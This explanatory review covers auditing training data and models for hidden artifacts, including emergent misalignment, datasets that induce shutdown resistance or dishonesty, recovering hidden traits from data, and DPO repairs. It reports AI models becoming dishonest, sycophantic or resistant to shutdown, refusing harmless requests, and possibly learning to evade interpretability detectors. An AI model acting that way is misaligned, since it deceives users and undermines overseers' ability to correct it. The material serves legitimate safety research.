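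Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 in language models trained to write insecure code. An auditor with suitable features could detect the security flaws, but those features don't show how the model will behave in conversation. A penalty for moving away from the original model can keep the bad behaviour narrow. However, similar penalties made subliminal learning stronger in experiments by Feng, Springer and colleagues, so a penalty that limits one problem may worsen the other.

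A dataset of business skills similarly made Claude Opus 4.7, a deployed commercial model, less honest, according to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, cited in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). The data looked ordinary and unrelated to honesty. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

### How well readers predict side effects

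Ye and colleagues, from the research organization Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well people can predict such effects. They collected 6,575 small datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and writing as if it were the 19th century. One dataset consists of everyday questions with no sign of distress, but a model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

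Twenty-five machine learning researchers read examples from 64 of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The results exclude four who failed a check with an obvious answer. The other 21 named a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, did so in 86%.

Chance is as high as 50% because most of the datasets caused several behaviours, and any of them counted as correct. If only the intended behaviour counts, the researchers were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. When any caused behaviour counted, someone who gave that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers. The 86% therefore overstates how well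 GPT-5.6 Sol analysed each dataset, though its 57% is still far better than chance.

The researchers also spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset and saw ten examples unless they asked for more. They read raw examples without a transparent model or any statistics. A fuller audit might do better, but sample answers have no label for a data surrogate to predict, so the auditor would first have to decide what to look for.

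Ye and colleagues first found the effects in a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets significantly increased the intended behaviour in all five. This suggests that most of the effects come more from the data than from one model's peculiarities, so it should be possible to predict them from the data. But the effects that were hardest to predict were also less general. When none of three language models could pick the intended behaviour from a list, only 53% of the datasets affected all five models, compared with 84% when all three picked it.

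The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and all the datasets were artificial and much smaller than those used for commercial models. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. The study is good evidence that harmless-looking data can have side effects, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training data has them.

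### Making hidden effects readable

People may not be able to read a trait in a list of numbers, but a program may still be able to extract it and put it into words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, do this by looking for the instruction that best explains the data. Let x be a question, y the teacher's answer, and p(y | x, s) the probability that the original model gives that answer under instruction s. They minimize

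L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s)

If the teacher's real instruction was s*, then on average

L(s) = L(s*) + D(s*, s)

where D measures how much the model's answers differ under the two instructions and is never negative. No other instruction can therefore fit better than the teacher's own, given enough data. Finding it among all possible texts is difficult, so they use an approximate method called SALVE:

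1. Put a block of adjustable numbers where the instruction would go, and tune them until the model predicts the data well.
2. Ask the same model to repeat its instructions in words.
3. Build up the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

SALVE was run 20 times on number sequences from teacher models instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and the text it recovered named the right animal 18 times. The best earlier method named it seven times, and seven others never did. The average loss was 0.523 with no instruction, 0.410 with the teacher's instruction and 0.437 with the recovered text, which therefore achieved about three-quarters of the real instruction's reduction in loss.

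SALVE also identified the animal in data that hardly changed the Llama models trained on it. Like a data surrogate, it can reveal a pattern in the data that a given model does not learn. The same data did affect those models when Hu and colleagues changed the training method, for example by training only the part of the model that represents individual words.

They also tried preference data selected with other researchers' methods, which can make a model sycophantic or malicious without any obvious sign. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three runs produced an instruction from which a language model could usually identify the trait. On randomly selected pairs, the recovered instructions almost never suggested either trait.

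This is a promising but so far partial answer to the problem. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a change to its internal activity rather than a written instruction. The recovered text can include invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in an instruction to be flattering. One short text may also capture only the strongest effect of a large dataset. All of the main tests used data that researchers had designed to have a hidden effect. An auditor should treat the text as a lead, then check that it improves predictions on held-out data and that a model trained on the dataset behaves as the text suggests.

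### Measuring an audit with planted artifacts

A clean result is more informative if the auditor knows what the audit would have found. The auditor can learn this by adding artifacts on purpose and counting how many the audit catches. Even obvious artifacts can be worth including, since four of the 25 researchers in the study by Ye and colleagues missed a behaviour that was written openly in the data.

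1. List the kinds of fault that matter for the dataset, such as a filled-in average, a leaked label, a telltale word, or a combination of two columns.
2. Make copies of the dataset and plant one fault in each. Vary how many rows it affects, such as 0.05%, 0.5% and 5%, and how reliably it predicts the label. Leave some copies unchanged.
3. Give the copies in random order to auditors who don't know which ones have changed, and have them carry out the whole audit, including the reading.
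4. Record how often they find each kind of fault, and how often they report one in an unchanged copy.
5. Train the opaque model on the altered copies, and test whether it relies on each planted fault.
6. Train the final model on the original data only.

The fifth step identifies the most serious failures, the faults that the model learned and the auditors missed. Varying a fault's strength shows where detection begins to fail. Hu and colleagues varied it by mixing numbers that carried a hidden preference with ordinary ones. SALVE began to name the preferred animal at about the same concentration at which the data began to change the student's preference, so it missed little that affected the student.

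A few successes are weak evidence of a high detection rate. If auditors find all of 10 planted faults, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval). Finding all of 20 raises that limit to 86%, and finding all of 60 raises it to 95%.

The detection rate determines how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a dataset contains a certain kind of fault. If the audit catches 80% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still about 26%. This assumes the auditor dismisses any false alarms.

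These rates apply only to faults like the planted ones. Liu and Yang's program scored perfectly on their stroke models, but only for the kinds of flaw it was written to find. Someone who does not know how the audit works should therefore design at least some of the planted faults.

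## Acting on a finding

Once an auditor has confirmed an artifact and shown that the opaque model relies on it, someone has to decide whether to change the data, the training or the way people use the model, or to replace the opaque model with the transparent one. Each choice has side effects, as the asthma pattern shows.

### Repairs for the asthma pattern

Caruana and colleagues list three ways to repair a neural network that has learned the pattern: remove the asthma column, retrain without the asthmatic patients, or change those patients' labels to "died". In a GAM, someone can also edit the asthma term directly.

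Wheezing was one of the 46 features in the real pneumonia records, so it is a realistic addition to the invented data. Suppose that 80% of the asthmatic patients and 5% of the others wheeze, and that wheezing itself has no effect on the risk of death. The table shows the risk that a well-fitted model would predict after each repair.

| Repair | Asthma and wheezing | Wheezing only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
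| None | 5.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Drop the asthma column and retrain | 7.2% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| Drop the asthmatic patients and retrain | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Relabel asthmatic patients as deaths | near 100% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Set the GAM's asthma term to zero | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

**Dropping the column** for asthma is the easiest repair but the least reliable. Of the 1,250 patients who wheeze, 800 have asthma, so wheezing now predicts survival. The model still rates asthmatic patients who wheeze as safer than average, and it now makes the same mistake with patients who wheeze for other reasons, whom the original model rated correctly. The auditor could drop wheezing too, but in real records it may be a useful warning sign.

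**Dropping the patients** removes the source of the pattern, so wheezing becomes harmless again. It also discards a tenth of the data, and the new model rates asthmatic patients as if they had no asthma, which probably understates their risk. The asthma column must also be removed, because it would have the same value in every remaining record and training could not determine how the network responds to the other value. Patients with chronic lung disease or chest pain remain in the data and may have received the same early care.

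**Changing the labels** ensures the model sends asthmatic patients to hospital, but it counts 950 survivors as deaths, which raises the death rate in the data from 10.4% to 19.9%. Caruana and colleagues note that this confuses care with death. The output now means "likely to die, or has asthma", so a hospital could not use it to decide who needs intensive care most urgently.

A milder version redefines the outcome for every patient. The 2005 pneumonia study counted severe complications and emergencies as well as deaths, so a patient saved by intensive care could still count as high risk. But the outcome has to reflect the patient's condition. Counting every admission to intensive care would include asthmatic patients whom doctors had sent there as a precaution.

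**Collecting better data** is the only repair that could show how asthmatic patients fare without the extra care. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomizing patients' care for this purpose is usually unethical. Hospitals could instead record the care each patient receives, but this helps only if some asthmatic patients receive ordinary treatment.

**Editing the GAM** requires no retraining. Each curve averages zero, so deleting one barely changes the average prediction, which moves from 10.4% to 10.2% in the invented data. Editing also leaves the wheezing curve unchanged, whereas refitting the model without the asthma column could make wheezing a proxy for asthma. But an EBM tends to share an effect among correlated features, so its wheezing curve may already contain part of the asthma effect. The editor should check that curve and any pair term that includes asthma. Setting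 the asthma term to zero treats asthma as harmless. A doctor could redraw the term to raise the risk, but would have to choose how much without data.

The hospital can also leave the model unchanged and have doctors decide about every asthmatic patient. This is safe when the fault is known and the affected group is easy to identify.

Accuracy on test patients is a poor measure of these repairs because the test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a successful repair should make the model fit them slightly worse. A more informative check is to switch the asthma and wheezing columns again and see whether the prediction still falls.

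### Filtering and balancing text

An auditor usually can't delete a telltale word from a text dataset, because the word is needed to interpret the text. The usual repair is to change the mix of examples by balancing or filtering. Balancing adds examples in which the same word appears with a different answer. For VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about pictures, researchers balanced the data by giving each question a second picture with a different answer. Filtering removes examples that a model solves too easily. Audit-Prune is a version of filtering that targets chosen features.

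Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that these methods cannot remove every accidental pattern and that it would be a mistake to try. They were responding to a proposal by Gardner and colleagues to treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. In a dataset that meets this standard, every word is equally common with every label:

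p(label | word) = 1 / (number of labels)

Schwartz and Stanovsky give a tiny example with four film verdicts.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so the dataset is balanced. But a model can still memorize pairs of words, and would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require adding each pair with the opposite label too, such as "very good" with a negative label. A model could then learn nothing from the dataset. The same is true of any dataset in which every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the artifacts and keep the useful patterns.

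They also argue that many simple correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and someone who asks about "the president" usually means the current one. Writers leave out most of the context that readers need, so a model needs sensible default assumptions.

Results on filtered datasets give their argument some support. The first models tested on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. On WinoGrande, another filtered dataset, scores rose from 79% to 90%. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute such gains to larger models finding subtler accidental patterns, though some of the improvement may have come from real skill.

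Schwartz and Stanovsky supply some of the good replies to this argument. They accept that balancing removes some spurious patterns and helps models generalize. They also make an exception for social biases, such as a correlation between gender and profession, where developers have good reason to stop a model from learning the default.

Their objection also applies much more strongly to removing every correlation than to removing a few that people have examined. They cite Eisenstein, who concluded that identifying spurious correlations takes knowledge of the subject. A transparent audit gives people with that knowledge a list of correlations to judge. They could balance "sleeping", which signals a contradiction in SNLI only because of how workers wrote the sentences, and leave "amazing" as a sign of a positive review.

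The loss of knowledge matters less for a benchmark, which is meant to test a model rather than teach it. It may also matter less for fine-tuning now that language models learn so much in pre-training. Schwartz and Stanovsky rely on this themselves when they recommend replacing large fine-tuning datasets with a few solved examples. But these examples can carry artifacts too, and GPT-3 ignored the premise more often after seeing nine solved examples.

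They also suggest letting models decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model a sentence saying that a film had, to the writer's great surprise, turned out differently than expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased, but the model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Without the option to abstain, a model has to rely on words like "great".

### Interventions in preference training

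Bhalla and colleagues, who predicted from the Dolci preference data what DPO would change, also tested four ways to prevent unwanted changes:

- **Filtering** removes preference pairs that teach the trait, or only the words that display it.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a penalty from the reward, r′ = r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty.
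- **Activation steering** pushes the model's internal activity towards the trait during training. The push already makes the trait likely, so training has less need to change the model itself. The researchers remove the push afterwards.
- **Inoculation prompting** does the same with words. During training only, the prompt asks for the trait, for example by telling the model to use bold text heavily.

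They first tried these methods on formatting. DPO on Dolci had made Llama-3.1-8B use more bold text, emojis, horizontal lines, tables and em dashes. They targeted one habit at a time and counted all five in the model's answers. Filtering out individual words and reward shaping came closest to restoring the rates from before DPO. These methods generally lowered accuracy only minimally on OLMES, a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. The results varied a lot with the tool used to detect the habit.

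Targeting one formatting habit usually reduced the others too. A simple classifier trained to detect one kind of formatting seemed to respond to formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific, but removed less of the targeted habit. Reducing several habits at once may be welcome if the goal is plainer answers, but an attempt to reduce only emojis could also remove useful tables.

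The effects on safety are easier to compare because Bhalla and colleagues tabulated them for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These are the averages across the models.

| Training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | OLMES accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 11.0% | 89.2% | 51.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 17.2% | 98.6% | 59.6% |
| DPO without 5% of the pairs | 7.9% | 95.2% | 59.3% |
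| DPO with steering | 11.2% | 92.9% | 59.6% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 2.3% | 86.7% | 59.6% |

Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which nearly eliminated harmful responses without lowering average accuracy. But three of the four models then answered fewer harmless requests than before DPO. Filtering prevented fewer harmful responses but kept most of DPO's gain on harmless requests, so it may be the better choice for a developer who worries about needless refusals. The table uses the best setting of each method for each model, so all three methods may do somewhat worse in new use. It omits inoculation prompting, which did not consistently improve safety.

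When Bhalla and colleagues steered the model on the chosen answers, the internal direction they used became less effective at controlling refusals. Steering on the rejected answers largely avoided this side effect. On the largest model, it reduced harmful responses to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% when steering on the chosen answers.

*Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of a broader version of this problem. If developers penalize whatever a detector finds, a model may learn the same behaviour in a form the detector misses. The post's author is unsure whether the methods of Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, avoid this. Reward shaping for refusals is probably less vulnerable than it sounds, because the researchers calculated the scores once, before DPO, from the fixed answers in the dataset, so training could not alter them. Training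 could still produce harmful behaviour that the scores didn't measure, so a developer should test the repaired model without using the same detector.

Narrow behaviours were harder to prevent. On 100 prompts about sensitive topics, the model invented 37 web links before DPO and 412 after it. Removing pairs whose chosen answers contained links reduced the number only to 354, and reward shaping at two strengths left it at 429 and 413. Removing the pairs that seemed to teach the model to recognize benchmarks did not help. The model identified the source of 28% of the test questions with the filter and 25% without it.

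*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's account of its own work, reports that the company could not fully remove the invented links or the flattery about physics, and suggests rewriting the data instead. The removal probably did not fully work because other examples teach similar behaviour, much as wheezing can be a proxy for asthma.

### Using the transparent model itself

These repairs address only known faults. The pneumonia team rejected its neural networks because it worried about undiscovered ones, and a clean audit reduces that worry without removing it. The alternative is to use the transparent model for the real decisions.

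In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against explaining black box models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere could replace it, so an explanation that can't replace the model must be wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) draws on this argument to conclude that readable models are often preferable for high-stakes decisions based on tables. The tree that imitated the VPN detector supports Rudin's point, since it matched every decision on the test data but identified the wrong bytes.

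The choice is easy if the transparent model is just as accurate, as it was in the 2015 hospital studies. On the pneumonia records, the GAM with pair terms had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees. For hospital readmission, both scored 0.783.

Broader comparisons are less favourable to GAMs. *GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared five kinds of GAM with six standard models on 12 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. In classification, the best GAM's F1 score was at most 0.012 below that of the best standard model. But choosing the best of five GAMs for each dataset overstates their performance, and two of the five were hard to read. On a regression dataset called Bike, the best GAM's typical error was 0.060, almost 50% larger than the best standard model's 0.041.

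*TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark for tabular data, shows a clearer gap. It ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of each dataset's best model was.

| Model, tuned and ensembled | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
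| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |

By these ratings, RealMLP would beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets. If the EBM misclassified 100 patients in 1,000, a 14.4% reduction would mean about 14 fewer mistakes. The EBM in the table combines several fitted models. A single tuned EBM, which would be easier to read, scored 1236.

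The performance gap between transparent and opaque models depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but weaker when the outcome depends on interactions among many features. Developers therefore have to measure the gap on their own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and checking how much each increase in complexity adds.

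The test data for this comparison should not let a model score better by relying on the artifact. The nPrintML attack detector was almost perfect on the public dataset but did badly on real campus traffic, so a comparison on the public dataset would have greatly overstated the value of an opaque model.

If the opaque model is still more accurate, there is a serious case for using it. At 100,000 patients a year, 14 fewer mistakes per 1,000 patients would mean 1,400 fewer mistakes. To justify using the transparent model instead, a hospital would need reason to believe that hidden faults in the opaque model could do more harm than those 1,400 extra mistakes.

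For images and free text, a transparent model can rarely replace the opaque one, so it is mainly useful for the audit. A GAM needs features that are meaningful on their own, and individual X-ray pixels don't have that kind of meaning. The network in Adelaide detected hip fractures almost perfectly, and no table of patient and hospital facts could show where a bone is broken.

A transparent model learns from the same faulty data as an opaque one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, notes that missing data and biased labels would be a challenge for any method, including GAMs. A readable model lets people find and edit the resulting faults, but only if they look carefully. In the experiment with planted faults in census data, data scientists found the faults in the columns only a quarter of the time.

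### What an audit report should record

An outside reader needs enough detail to repeat the audit and question its conclusions. The report should include:

- **The data.** Record the version, the number of rows, the preparation code, and which columns the transparent model did and did not receive.
- **The transparent model.** Give the algorithm, software version, settings and accuracy, along with the score from guessing. "A GAM" is too vague, because Chang and colleagues found that equally accurate GAMs can contradict one another.
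- **The curves or rules.** Show each curve with its error bars and a histogram of the data. Caruana and colleagues would also add summary statistics, several measures of importance, and links to reference information such as normal ranges.
- **Every suspicious pattern.** Include the ones the auditors dismissed, with the reason and the role of the person who explained them.
- **Tests of the opaque model.** Identify the version tested and include tests that found nothing.
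- **The audit's detection rate.** Report how many planted artifacts the auditors found, by kind and size, and how many false alarms they raised.
- **The repair.** List every setting tried, not just the best one, and any effects on other groups or behaviours.
- **The limits.** Name the intended use and the changes that would require a new audit, such as a new hospital or another round of training.

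The entry for each finding should list the evidence for the three claims separately. An entry for the asthma pattern in the invented data might look like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Is the pattern in the data? | Yes. 50 of 1,000 asthmatic patients died, compared with 990 of 9,000 others. The gap is −0.85 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.15. |
| Does the network use it? | Yes. Switching asthma and wheezing together changes its output by −0.82. Switching asthma alone changes it by −0.05. |
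| Would it do harm? | Probably, if the hospital uses the network for admissions. Doctors attribute the pattern to early intensive care, but the records do not include treatment. |
| What did the team change? | It removed the asthmatic patients and the asthma column, then retrained. Doctors will decide on asthmatic patients themselves. |

Readers can check much more when they have the data and the models. Ai2 (2026), the developer of the OLMo models, describes how its public data, training recipes and intermediate models made Goodfire's study possible. Goodfire could trace a loss of safety to individual preference pairs, change one part of the training, and compare the result with Ai2's official models. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, but it could publish the code and counts behind each finding and let an outside auditor run further tests on the hospital's computers.
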